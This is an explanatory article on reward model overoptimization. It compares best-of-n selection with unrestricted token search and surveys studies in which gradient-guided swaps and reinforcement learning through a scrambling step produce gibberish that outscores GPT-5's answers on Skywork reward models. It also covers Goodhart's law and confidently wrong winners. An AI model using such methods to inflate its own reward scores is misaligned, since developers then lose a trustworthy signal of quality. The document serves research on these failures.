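# Why choosing among a language model's samples gives readable text while unrestricted search against a reward model gives gibberish

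## Two ways to look for text that a reward model scores highly

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like the answer. AI developers use reward models to train language models and to pick the best of several answers that a language model has written.

One way to find text that a reward model scores highly is to sample several answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. Another is to search all possible strings without using the language model. Sampling usually returns readable prose, while unrestricted search often returns gibberish that can score higher than good answers on the same reward model. This difference most likely depends on how probable each string is under the language model.

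### Where the probabilities and the scores come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, along with things like punctuation, emoji and fragments of code. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole string is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, a formula that the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, write as

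$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

Such products shrink quickly as answers get longer. If every token in a hundred-token answer has probability one half, the whole answer has probability of about $10^{-30}$. Any particular long answer is therefore improbable, even a good one, and gibberish differs only in being far less probable. The language model that supplies the candidate answers is called the base model.

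Developers usually build a reward model out of a language model too, by adding a small output layer that returns one number. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the answer that a judge preferred. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard recipe, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preference: the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores,

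$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Adding ten points to every score would not change these chances. Training adjusts the network until the preferred answers tend to score higher. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this logistic regression on score differences, and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of value. It recommends checking accuracy on held-out pairs, calibration and downstream behavior.

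People or language models wrote the answers in those pairs, both for training and for checking. Nobody asks a judge to compare two strings of random tokens. The network returns a number for any input, including such a string, but nothing in its training makes that number reflect anyone's opinion of the string.

The scores are more reliable on ordinary text, but still imperfect. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), notes that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and a reward model that fits its labels well will learn to do the same.

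### The two procedures

Best-of-n works like this:

1. Give the base model a prompt and draw n answers.
2. Score each answer with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the rest.

The base model does not change. Lambert adds that the premium tiers of chat products often use related techniques that do extra computation to get a better answer.

Unrestricted search goes as follows:

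1. Start from any string of tokens, which may be random.
2. Propose changes that replace one or more tokens with others.
3. Score the changed strings with the reward model and keep the best one if it beats the current string.
4. Repeat until no proposed change helps or the computing budget runs out.

"Unrestricted" means only that the search doesn't penalize or exclude strings for being improbable under the base model. There may well be a fixed limit on their length.

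When a reply is only one token long, a search can score every possible reply. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This took about 256,000 scores for each reward model built on Google's Gemma and about 128,000 for each one built on Meta's Llama 3. The Gemma vocabulary allows some 66 billion two-token replies, so a search for longer replies needs a way to choose which ones to score.

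A gradient gives the slope of the score with respect to each input number. With an image, one can search for a higher score by following that slope, making a pixel slightly brighter and checking again. Text can't be changed in such small steps because each token is one entry in a list, and the point halfway between "cat" and "seven" is not a token.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way around this for text classifiers, and the same arithmetic works on a reward model. They write each position in the text as a row of slots, one for each entry in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the slot of the token that is there and 0 everywhere else. The network can compute slopes for all the slots, including the empty ones. The estimated gain from replacing token a with token b is then the slope at b minus the slope at a:

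$$\text{gain}(a \to b) \approx \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_a}.$$

One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every possible swap at every position. Checking the swaps one at a time in a 133-token string with a 128,000-token vocabulary would take about 17 million forward passes. In one of their examples, changing a single letter, from "mood" to "mooP", changed the classification of a news story about Soweto from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%.

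The slope is exact only for infinitely small changes, and a token swap is a large one. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), which uses reward gradients to choose tokens during generation, warns that they can be noisy or semantically inconsistent. The search therefore uses gradients to shortlist swaps, then runs the reward model on each resulting string to get its actual score. A search can also work without gradients by trying random swaps and keeping any that raise the score. This requires no access to the network's internals, but it takes many more tries to find each improvement.

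### A toy example

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the base model can give only four answers. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Base probability | Cost in nats | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | 0.60 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Perhaps Melbourne." | 0.39 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| "Sydney, without any doubt." | 0.01 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| "ureCanb ;; thus% gratgrat" | e^-40 | 40 | 9.0 |

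A nat is the unit of natural-log probability, so a string with probability $e^{-40}$ has a negative log probability of 40 nats. The reward model in the example overrates confident answers, so it scores Sydney 0.6 points above Canberra. It also gives the last string, which is gibberish, a score of 9.0. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this implies that judges would prefer the gibberish to "Canberra." 999 times in 1,000, though no judge ever compared the two.

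The base model's support is the set of strings to which it gives a probability above zero, which includes all four answers. A real language model's support includes practically every string, because the function that turns the network's output into probabilities never returns exactly zero. (Some sampling settings cut off the least likely tokens, which shrinks the support.) So support alone cannot explain why samples stay readable. Effective support is more useful here. It is the set of strings probable enough to turn up within a given number of samples. Ten draws will usually turn up Canberra and Melbourne, a thousand will almost certainly turn up Sydney as well, and the gibberish would take on the order of $10^{17}$ draws.

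| Procedure | Usual winner | Density ratio of the winner | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | Canberra (90% of runs) | 1.5 | 0.6 nats |
| Best of 1,000 | Sydney (over 99.9% of runs) | 100 | 4.6 nats |
| Unrestricted search | The gibberish (whenever the search succeeds) | about 2 × 10^17 | 40 nats |

The density ratio is how many times more probable a string is after selection than under the base model. Sydney goes from one chance in a hundred to near certainty, a ratio of 100. Best-of-n can never push this ratio above n, whereas unrestricted search has no such ceiling. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio over the answers that the procedure returns. With $P$ for the probabilities after selection and $Q$ for those of the base model,

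$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

For best-of-n, a simple formula gives the KL divergence from the original model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 6 nats for a thousand samples and about 10 for 60,000, the most they drew. Sixty times as many samples therefore add about 4 nats. The formula assumes that no two draws tie. In the toy example most of them do, so a thousand draws come to only 4.6 nats.

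When developers train a language model against a reward model, they commonly subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the base model. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the penalty's main purpose is to keep the outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate.

Kwa and colleagues also give a real figure to compare with the invented 40. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha both to score 16,000 samples from the language model Llama 7B-chat and to guide a gradient-based token search for 1,000 rounds. The best string the search found was 133 tokens long and had a negative log-probability of about 1,340 nats under Llama, or roughly ten nats per token. Llama would be expected to produce that exact string about once in $10^{582}$ samples.

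The figure can mislead, because any particular ordinary reply is also improbable. If each token of a 133-token reply has probability one half, the reply's negative log probability is about 92 nats. But readable replies are so numerous that together they take up nearly all of the base model's probability, so a sample is almost certain to be readable. For long answers, the chance of sampling a given kind of string depends on the total probability of all such strings, and the probability of one string is only a rough guide to that total.

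### Two failures, and the names for them

"Sydney, without any doubt." and "ureCanb ;; thus% gratgrat" are both bad answers with high scores. The second is gibberish, meaning that a human reader cannot read it as language. (A heap of cheerful words with no grammar is not gibberish in this sense, because a reader can still extract a meaning from it.) The first is readable but wrong. A reader can detect the gibberish at a glance or by checking its probability under the base model. Neither check detects the error in the Sydney answer, which will misinform a reader who does not know the capital of Australia.

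Readable output is therefore weak evidence of good output. In the toy example, going from ten draws to a thousand raises the winning score from 2.0 to 2.6 and replaces a right answer with a wrong one, though the text is still readable. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization, meaning that past some point, a higher reward score goes with lower true quality.

Overoptimization is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, split the law into four mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, then refined:

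- Regressional: whoever selects for a high measurement also selects for errors that happen to inflate it.
- Causal: someone raises the measure by a route that bypasses the goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the fact that people are selecting on the measure.
- Extremal: selection pushes into unfamiliar extremes, where the measure no longer tracks the goal.

Garrabrant illustrates the extremal kind with basketball. Taller people tend to be better at the game, but the tallest person on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant say this can happen either because the measure was a simplification that was accurate only within the range of the data, or because the real relationship changes beyond a certain point. A reward model's score for random tokens looks like a clear case of the first.

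Gao and colleagues classify a reward model's failures on unfamiliar text as extremal Goodhart. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The result is a tedious answer in good English, so extremal Goodhart can produce readable but bad text as well as gibberish.

Yudkowsky argues in *Edge instantiation* (2016) that for most goals one might write down, the highest-scoring option is an odd extreme that the person who set the goal would hardly recognize as an instance of it. The entry's best-known example is an AI whose goal is to produce smiles and which fills space with microscopic smiley faces, because more of them fit when each is smaller.

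### Kind or degree?

In principle, best-of-n and unrestricted search differ only in degree. With enough samples, every string the model can produce will appear, and best-of-n will return the one that scores highest. Garrabrant gives a mathematical example in which two correlated quantities have a bell-shaped joint distribution, with everything outside a large circle cut off. We draw many points and keep the one with the highest value of one quantity. At first, more draws improve both quantities. With enough draws, the circle's boundary determines the outcome instead of the correlation, and the chosen point lies at the edge, where the selected quantity is at its maximum and the other has fallen back to its average.

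Reaching gibberish by choosing among samples may take something like $10^{582}$ of them, which would make the two methods different in kind for practical purposes. That would change if a cleverer procedure, such as one that selects after every sentence instead of once at the end, could reach gibberish with a feasible amount of compute. The difference also offers less protection against other failures, since far too few samples to reach gibberish may still be enough to reach Sydney.

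## Experiments: searching a reward model's inputs without restriction

Three studies have searched real reward models for high-scoring strings with no penalty for improbable text. Christian and colleagues scored every one-token answer, then searched for strings of up to about twenty tokens. Kwa and colleagues searched among strings of 133 tokens. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched among strings of about two thousand tokens in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. The highest-scoring strings they found ranged from sensible words at one token to complete gibberish at two thousand, although the studies also differ in many ways other than length.

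### Every one-token answer

A search that tries every token always finds the highest-scoring one. Christian and colleagues took nine reward models from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and added the best 2-billion-parameter model. The largest model had 27 billion parameters.

On the one-word question about the greatest thing ever, "LOVE" scored highest under the 2-billion-parameter model, built on Gemma, at 4.56, followed by "felicity" and several other spellings of "love". "Sonder", which a writer coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid as one's own, also scored well. Under a 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer, built on Llama, "freedom" scored highest, at 3.36. The closest thing to junk near the top of either list was ".life", which ranked sixth on the Llama list.

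The Gemma model's average score across the vocabulary was −5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so "LOVE" scored about seven standard deviations above average. All ten models gave most tokens low scores and a few much higher ones, though for one model the skew was very slight.

Slurs and words for violence were at the bottom of the Gemma list. The Llama list ended mostly in fragments of code, with ".assertFalse" last at −11.4. Names of minority groups also scored very low under both models. Christian and colleagues think this is because such names appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of the training data.

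The winners may be sensible partly because reward models start out as language models. Christian and colleagues found that more common words scored higher under eight of the ten models, and under five of them after allowing for how positive the words were. They suspect that the original language model's statistics carry over into the scores. If so, a reward model's score has a mild built-in penalty for unusual text.

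The highest-scoring candidate can be readable and still be a poor answer. When the candidates were several thousand names of things and ideas from a public ranking website, five reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first.

### Strings of two to twenty tokens

For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used gradients to shortlist token swaps. They ran this search only on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The number of tokens stays fixed, so a search that starts from three x's ends with three tokens.

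With the one-word question, the best results were `** LIFE.` at 9.4 and `** LOVE **` at 9.0. Double asterisks mark bold type in Markdown, which chatbots commonly use. The bare token "LOVE" had scored 4.56, so the asterisks alone added about 4.5 points. The Bradley–Terry formula implies that a judge would prefer the version with asterisks 99% of the time, which is hard to believe. People may well like bold type in long answers, and the reward model seems to have generalized this to a one-word answer.

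For strings of about twenty tokens, Christian and colleagues asked simply, "What is the best thing ever?" A search that started from a row of x's ended with this string, which scored 9.68:

`Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.** Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!`

Another search started from a grammatical reply that there is no objectively best thing and that everyone has their own preferences. It ended with a string that scored 9.34, which still describes the matter as subjective but finishes "congratulations ENJOY dearly bespoke bliss." Both winning strings are ungrammatical but not gibberish, because a reader can tell roughly what each one means. When the question was about the worst thing ever, one winning string ended with "This famous response WINS!"

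Two searches for the lowest score did end in gibberish, with runs of code fragments such as "invokingState". One started from a row of x's and reached −16.97. The other started from a dozen of the highest-scoring single words, including "LOVE", "HOPE" and "bliss", and reached −16.25.

The same method can therefore produce gibberish at about this length, so something else must explain why the high-scoring strings stayed half-readable. The most likely reason is that on-topic English words raised this model's score and code fragments lowered it near the starting points that Christian and colleagues tried.

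That leaves open whether some gibberish of the same length would score above 9.68. The best three-token string had already scored 9.4, so the extra tokens added almost nothing, though the question was also worded differently. A more thorough search might well have found a higher-scoring string. Christian and colleagues also don't report scores for answers sampled from a language model, so it is unclear whether these strings would outscore a good ordinary reply.

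### Random, sampled and searched strings

Besides the searched strings, Kwa and colleagues used Starling to score the 16,000 ordinary samples from Llama, each a continuation of five random tokens. They also scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 tokens, with every token drawn uniformly at random.

Kwa and colleagues wanted to know how quickly high scores become rare, because their theorems show that the value of a KL penalty depends on it. A simulation with numbers in place of text illustrates why this matters. Each draw had a true quality and an error, and they kept the draw with the highest sum. When the errors followed a bell curve, the winner's true quality kept rising up to 65,536 draws. When extreme errors were more common than in a bell curve, the winner's true quality usually began to fall at around 100 or 1,000 draws.

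Starling's scores for the Llama samples looked roughly bell-shaped. Its scores for random strings were harder to classify, with one outlier and somewhat more high scores than a bell curve would predict. So even without any search, a few random strings score unusually well for gibberish.

The best string found by search scored 2.24. The paper gives the average score for Llama's own output as 0.33, but the correct value is probably −0.33, because the paper also states that using the searched string 1% of the time would raise the average reward by 0.0257, which is true only if the average was negative. The string therefore probably beat the average by 2.6 points, or by 1.9 if the printed value is right. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an average sample would still win about one in fourteen comparisons with the string if the gap is 2.6, or one in eight if it is 1.9.

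Best-of-n returns the best sample, however, and the paper's text doesn't give the top score among the 16,000, which could have been higher or lower than the searched string's. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top one should be roughly four standard deviations above the average. The searched string would then beat it only if the standard deviation was below about 0.65 points, or 0.5 if the printed average is right.

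The searched string had an average negative log-probability of about 10.1 nats per token under Llama. Guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary would give 10.4, so Llama predicted this string barely better than chance. The string must be either gibberish or a jumble of unrelated words.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated how much such a string could raise a language model's average reward in training. Suppose the model behaved like Llama 99% of the time and produced the string found by search the other 1%. Its KL divergence from Llama would be 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by 0.0257 points. By the usual formula for best-of-n, picking the best of about 1.7 million samples would give the same divergence. Kwa and colleagues conclude that selecting for high reward among Llama's own outputs would raise the average reward far more for the same divergence.

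The string found by search may also have scored modestly because the search was weak. The search ran for eight hours on a single GPU, and Kwa and colleagues say stronger methods might find much higher scores. An earlier post in the same series, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), reported that the highest scores on two reward models, with about 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, were below 100. This result matters for the theorems, which concern rewards that can grow without limit, but it is less reassuring about gibberish, which can outscore a good answer with far fewer than 100 points.

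### A search that leaves natural language

Zhang and colleagues looked for strings that people would recognize as gibberish but a reward model would score above a good answer. They trained a language model with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce strings that have scored highly. They say earlier attacks of this kind on reward models had produced only readable text. A language model in training learns from the strings it writes, and it rarely writes gibberish.

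To get around this, Zhang and colleagues put a fixed scrambling step between the language model and the reward model. This step replaced the tokens in the language model's response with others, and the reward model scored the result. Almost all of the reward model's input was nonsense from the start, and training did not penalize moving further from ordinary text. The method needs only the reward model's scores, not access to its internals.

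This design fits the probability-based explanation. Scrambling changes which strings are probable, so a learner that would otherwise try readable answers tries gibberish instead.

Zhang and colleagues targeted two reward models from the developer Skywork, each with 8 billion parameters. One was built on Llama 3.1 and ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the leaderboard. The other was built on Qwen3. They tried two scrambling schemes, labeled A and B here, and tested the results on 100 prompts from outside the training set. For each prompt, they scored eight strings found by search under each scheme, eight strings of random tokens and one answer by GPT-5.

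| Strings | Llama-based model: average score | Llama-based model: share above GPT-5 | Qwen-based model: average score | Qwen-based model: share above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1% |
| Searched, scheme A | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Searched, scheme B | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

The two reward models use different scales, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

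One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. GPT-5's story scored 30.6 under the Llama-based reward model, while a string found by search scored 43.75. The string repeated code words such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" over and over among punctuation and scraps of several languages. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores imply odds of about 500,000 to 1 that a judge would prefer the string to the story.

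Under scheme B, even the lowest-scoring of the eight strings for each prompt averaged 42.8 with the Llama-based model, so the high averages do not come from a few outliers. The test prompts were new, so the language model must have learned patterns that score well with almost any question.

Scrambling alone did not produce the high scores. Before training, scheme B's strings averaged −18.2 under the Llama-based reward model, and only nine of the 800 scored higher than GPT-5's answer. The scrambling stayed the same throughout training, so the 62-point rise came entirely from changes in what the language model wrote.

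Zhang and colleagues also tested whether shorter strings of the repeated fragments would score well. Using only scheme A and the Llama-based model, they cut the strings off at intervals of 256 tokens and scored what was left. The shortest pieces averaged below zero. At 1,792 tokens the average was still only about 7, below GPT-5's 17.5, but at the full 2,048 tokens it rose to more than 30.

Training had rewarded only complete strings, so this test can't rule out short gibberish with a high score. But it does show that the beginning of a string can poorly predict the score of the whole. A search that scored unfinished strings and dropped the weak ones might well have discarded these strings.

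GPT-5 gave only one answer per prompt, so the comparison with it doesn't test best-of-n. The best of several thousand answers would have scored higher, by an unknown amount. None of the three studies compares best-of-n with unrestricted search on the same reward model using equal compute. Kwa and colleagues came closest, scoring samples and searched strings with the same reward model and using similar amounts of compute, about five GPU-hours for the plots of random and sampled strings and eight for the search. But they weren't trying to match the compute, and without the best sample's score we can't tell which method scored higher.

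### Random gibberish and searched gibberish

Although the reward models overrated the searched strings, the random strings show that they don't overrate gibberish in general. Under the Llama-based model, random strings averaged 21 points below GPT-5's answers, and none of the 800 beat the answer to the same prompt. Under the Qwen-based model, 1% did, perhaps because GPT-5's answer to one of the prompts scored unusually badly. The one-token results fit this too, since Christian and colleagues found that the average token scored about ten points below "LOVE".

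Scores for gibberish also vary widely. The scrambled text from before training scored about 15 points lower than random tokens under the same reward model, though a reader would dismiss both at a glance.

Random strings can score badly even though some gibberish scores very well, because there are so many possible strings. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than $10^{10{,}000}$ different strings of 2,048 tokens. If only one in $10^{100}$ scored above a good answer, more than $10^{9{,}900}$ strings would still do so. A random sample of 800 would almost certainly contain none of them.

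Drawing more random strings would be very unlikely to produce one that scores as high as GPT-5's average. The best of the eight random strings for each prompt averaged −2.3 under the Llama-based model, only about one point above the average for all of them. If the scores followed a bell curve with that spread, GPT-5's average would be about 27 standard deviations away. The true distribution may have more high scores than a bell curve, as Starling's scores for random strings did, but hardly enough to close that gap. A directed search can do better because it builds on small improvements.

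The score must depend heavily on how tokens are arranged, not only on which tokens appear, because random strings draw on the same code fragments as the searched ones and still score badly. Similar fragments can also appear in both low-scoring and high-scoring answers. ".assertFalse" was the worst one-token answer under one of the reward models that Christian and colleagues tested. The very similar "assertNotNull" appears in a string that scored 20.75 under the Qwen-based model of Zhang and colleagues, where GPT-5's answer to the same prompt scored 18.5. The two results come from different reward models, so they don't conflict.

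A string does not score higher just because the base model is unlikely to write it. The reward model's scores can be too high or too low on text very different from what people judged, and a search for the maximum finds strings whose scores are too high. Best-of-n also picks the highest score, but only among samples from the base model, where errors are usually smaller and the text is nearly always readable.

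A developer who tested the top-ranked reward model on random strings would see low scores and might conclude that it handles gibberish well. The developer would have to search for high-scoring gibberish to discover the problem.

### Why some winners are more readable than others

Christian and colleagues found broken English about love, while Zhang and colleagues found text that no person could read. The two studies used different reward models and started their searches in different places, and the strings in one were about a hundred times longer than in the other. No experiment varies these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

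The starting text clearly has some influence on the result. In the twenty-token searches, the one that began with a grammatical reply kept part of its message, while the one that began with x's ended with a different message and a similar score. Both probably stopped at a local peak, where no single swap the search tried would raise the score. Zhang and colleagues started from scrambled text, which had no message to keep.

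Length probably also matters. A one-token reply is almost always a word or a fragment, and in a search of all of them, words scored highest. Longer strings allow far more combinations that nobody judged, and in the prefix test some high scores appeared only at great length, though that test covered only one scheme and one reward model.

The choice of reward model affects at least the size of the problem. Gibberish found by search scored 16 to 26 points above GPT-5's average under the Llama-based model and 7 to 9 points above it under the Qwen-based one. Scheme B scored higher under the Llama-based model, while scheme A scored higher under the Qwen-based one. Because the two models use different scales, the share of strings that beat GPT-5 is a safer comparison, and it was above 90% in all four cases.

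The kind of nonsense also depends on what the score overrates. Kwa and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small language model on a reward with a deliberate flaw. The reward included a bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared and was occasionally enormous. Training also included a KL penalty, so the search was not unrestricted. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than normal. Later, its answers filled up with the word, and the reward passed one billion.

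## Experiments: choosing the best of many samples

In most best-of-n experiments, the winner's true quality improves at first as n grows, and with weaker reward models it later declines. Readability is harder to judge because researchers usually measure quality or correctness and seldom print the winning answers. Gao and colleagues printed winners for a single question, with n up to 30,000. All of these answers are readable, but most are wrong.

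### A second reward model as the judge

Paying people to judge the winners at every n would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. For each n, they picked the answer with the highest proxy score out of n samples and looked up its gold score.

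The proxy score kept rising with n, while the gold score rose and then fell. The curve that fit the gold score best depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base model:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here R is the gain in gold score over an average sample, α sets how fast quality improves at the start, and β sets how soon it turns down. The peak is at d = α/2β. The gain returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because the KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, quality declines slowly as n increases. If quality peaked at n = 30, for example, under this formula it would not return to its starting level until about n = 46,000.

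Gao and colleagues chose this formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000. They then drew up to 60,000 samples per question, and the formula predicted the new results well. With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and declined more gently. A base model with 6 billion parameters gave better answers overall than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

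They ran the same test with reinforcement learning, and there a different curve fit:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

At equal KL divergence, reinforcement learning produced less improvement than best-of-n and also less overoptimization. Best-of-n stays within a few nats of the base model, and almost all of that divergence comes from raising the score. Reinforcement learning also changes the model in ways that don't affect the score, and these changes add to the KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy score instead, the results looked much more similar, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

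They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods of optimization. This matters for any explanation based on probability, because KL divergence doesn't show which strings became more probable. For example, best-of-n could reach the same KL divergence as the mixture of Llama and a searched string that Kwa and colleagues calculated, but it could not reach the improbable string in that mixture.

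### The winners for one question

Gao and colleagues printed the winning answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The base model had 1.2 billion parameters and the proxy reward model had 12 million.

| n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels, moisture and sore eyes | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
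| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado, "a swirling cloud of swirling air" | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock to look for fossils | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity" | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The selected answer is right at n = 10. At larger n, the selected answers are longer, more technical and confidently wrong, but none is gibberish. The least coherent text in the table is the single unselected sample, which begins with the stray word "Crime" and drifts from mussels to whether something will hurt the writer's eyes. So in this case selection made the text more coherent while moving it away from the right answer.

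The gold reward model also scores the pothole slightly above the sponge, so its scores are an imperfect measure of truth. Errors that the two reward models share might not show up in a curve of gold scores, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that different reward models may be substantially correlated. This example is only one question, however, and they note that gold scores for individual questions are much less regular than the averages.

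They also mention that in other experiments with the same kind of prompts, optimized models gave very long answers when short ones would have been better. They don't state their sampling temperature.

### More preference data

Gao and colleagues found that more training data for the proxy gave better results, but they found no simple formula for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold reward model was built on Llama and had 70 billion parameters, while their proxies were built on Qwen3 and had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score it reached when choosing among n answers, for any n up to 8,192.

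This peak rose almost linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where M is the number of comparisons. That growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from about 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy alone aren't enough to tell which logarithmic form is right. The square root fit better for the two larger proxies.

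Aouad and colleagues derive this form from a simple model. Suppose the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data give no information about the rest. If only a fraction p of answers are relevant to a given prompt, there are about 2pM relevant answers to choose from. The best of that many draws is limited in how far it can lie above the average. A KL divergence of K nats imposes a limit of the same kind, and the stricter of the two applies:

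$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so once n is several times larger than the number of relevant comparisons, drawing more samples no longer raises the bound. The bound alone doesn't explain why quality should fall. A real reward model can also do better than this analysis suggests, because it generalizes from judged answers to similar unjudged ones. The gold scores also didn't follow a bell curve exactly. For all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distribution had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

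The safe number of samples depends on the reward model. A thousand samples may be too many for a reward model trained on 600 comparisons but still useful for one trained on 300,000.

### Right and wrong answers to math problems

A program can check the final answer to a math problem, which is more reliable than scoring it with a gold reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, among other tests. They drew about 20,000 answers to each problem at temperature 1, which means they sampled from the model's unadjusted probabilities. They then repeatedly took random subsets of up to 8,192 answers and ran best-of-n on each.

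With OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy first rose with n and then fell, while the reward score of the selected samples kept rising. By n = 8,192, accuracy was below that of a single random sample for all four base models. The other three reward models still improved accuracy at that point. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on GSM8K between one sample and the best of 8,192.

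| Base model | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |

The answer selected from the same 8,192 Mistral-7B samples can be much better or noticeably worse than average, depending on the reward model, so a large n is not harmful in itself.

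These figures understate the damage from oversampling with OASST because they compare the end of the curve with its start, not its peak. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports both the peak and the final accuracy for the same reward model, using a different base model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and n up to 512. Accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at n = 512 on GSM8K, from 11.5% to 8.5% on harder competition problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

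The last of these declines is by far the steepest in any of these studies. Choosing the best of 500 samples gives a KL divergence of only about 5 nats from the base model, so the chosen sample can be wrong almost every time even when selection has barely moved away from that model.

### How wrong answers come to win

Drawing more answers can hurt even when a reward model scores right answers higher on average. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, examined the scores behind such declines. They used an existing collection with 10,000 answers to each problem, covering 2,878 pairings of a language model with a problem from mathematics, formal proof or programming contests. They scored every answer with six highly ranked reward models and simulated best-of-n by drawing n answers from each pool a thousand times.

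Right answers had the higher average score in about 89% of cases, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer. With a few samples, that answer usually comes from the group with the higher average, but with thousands it can come from the group with the wider spread, as Yano and colleagues also show mathematically. In some of their settings accuracy rose steadily with n, and in others it leveled off or fell. Meanwhile the chance that the pool contained at least one right answer kept growing, so the reward model was scoring some wrong answers above right ones in the same pool.

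Huang and colleagues plotted the scores for one GSM8K problem and found that ArmoRM gave its highest score to a right answer, so a large enough n would always return a right answer to that problem. Both results suggest that a reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to what it will select from a large pool. Tests on ordinary pairs of answers mostly measure accuracy in the middle of the score distribution, while best-of-n depends only on the scores at the top.

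Two of the reward models in the study by Yano and colleagues appear to be the Skywork models that Zhang and colleagues fooled with gibberish, so a reward model that gibberish can fool can still be useful for choosing among samples.
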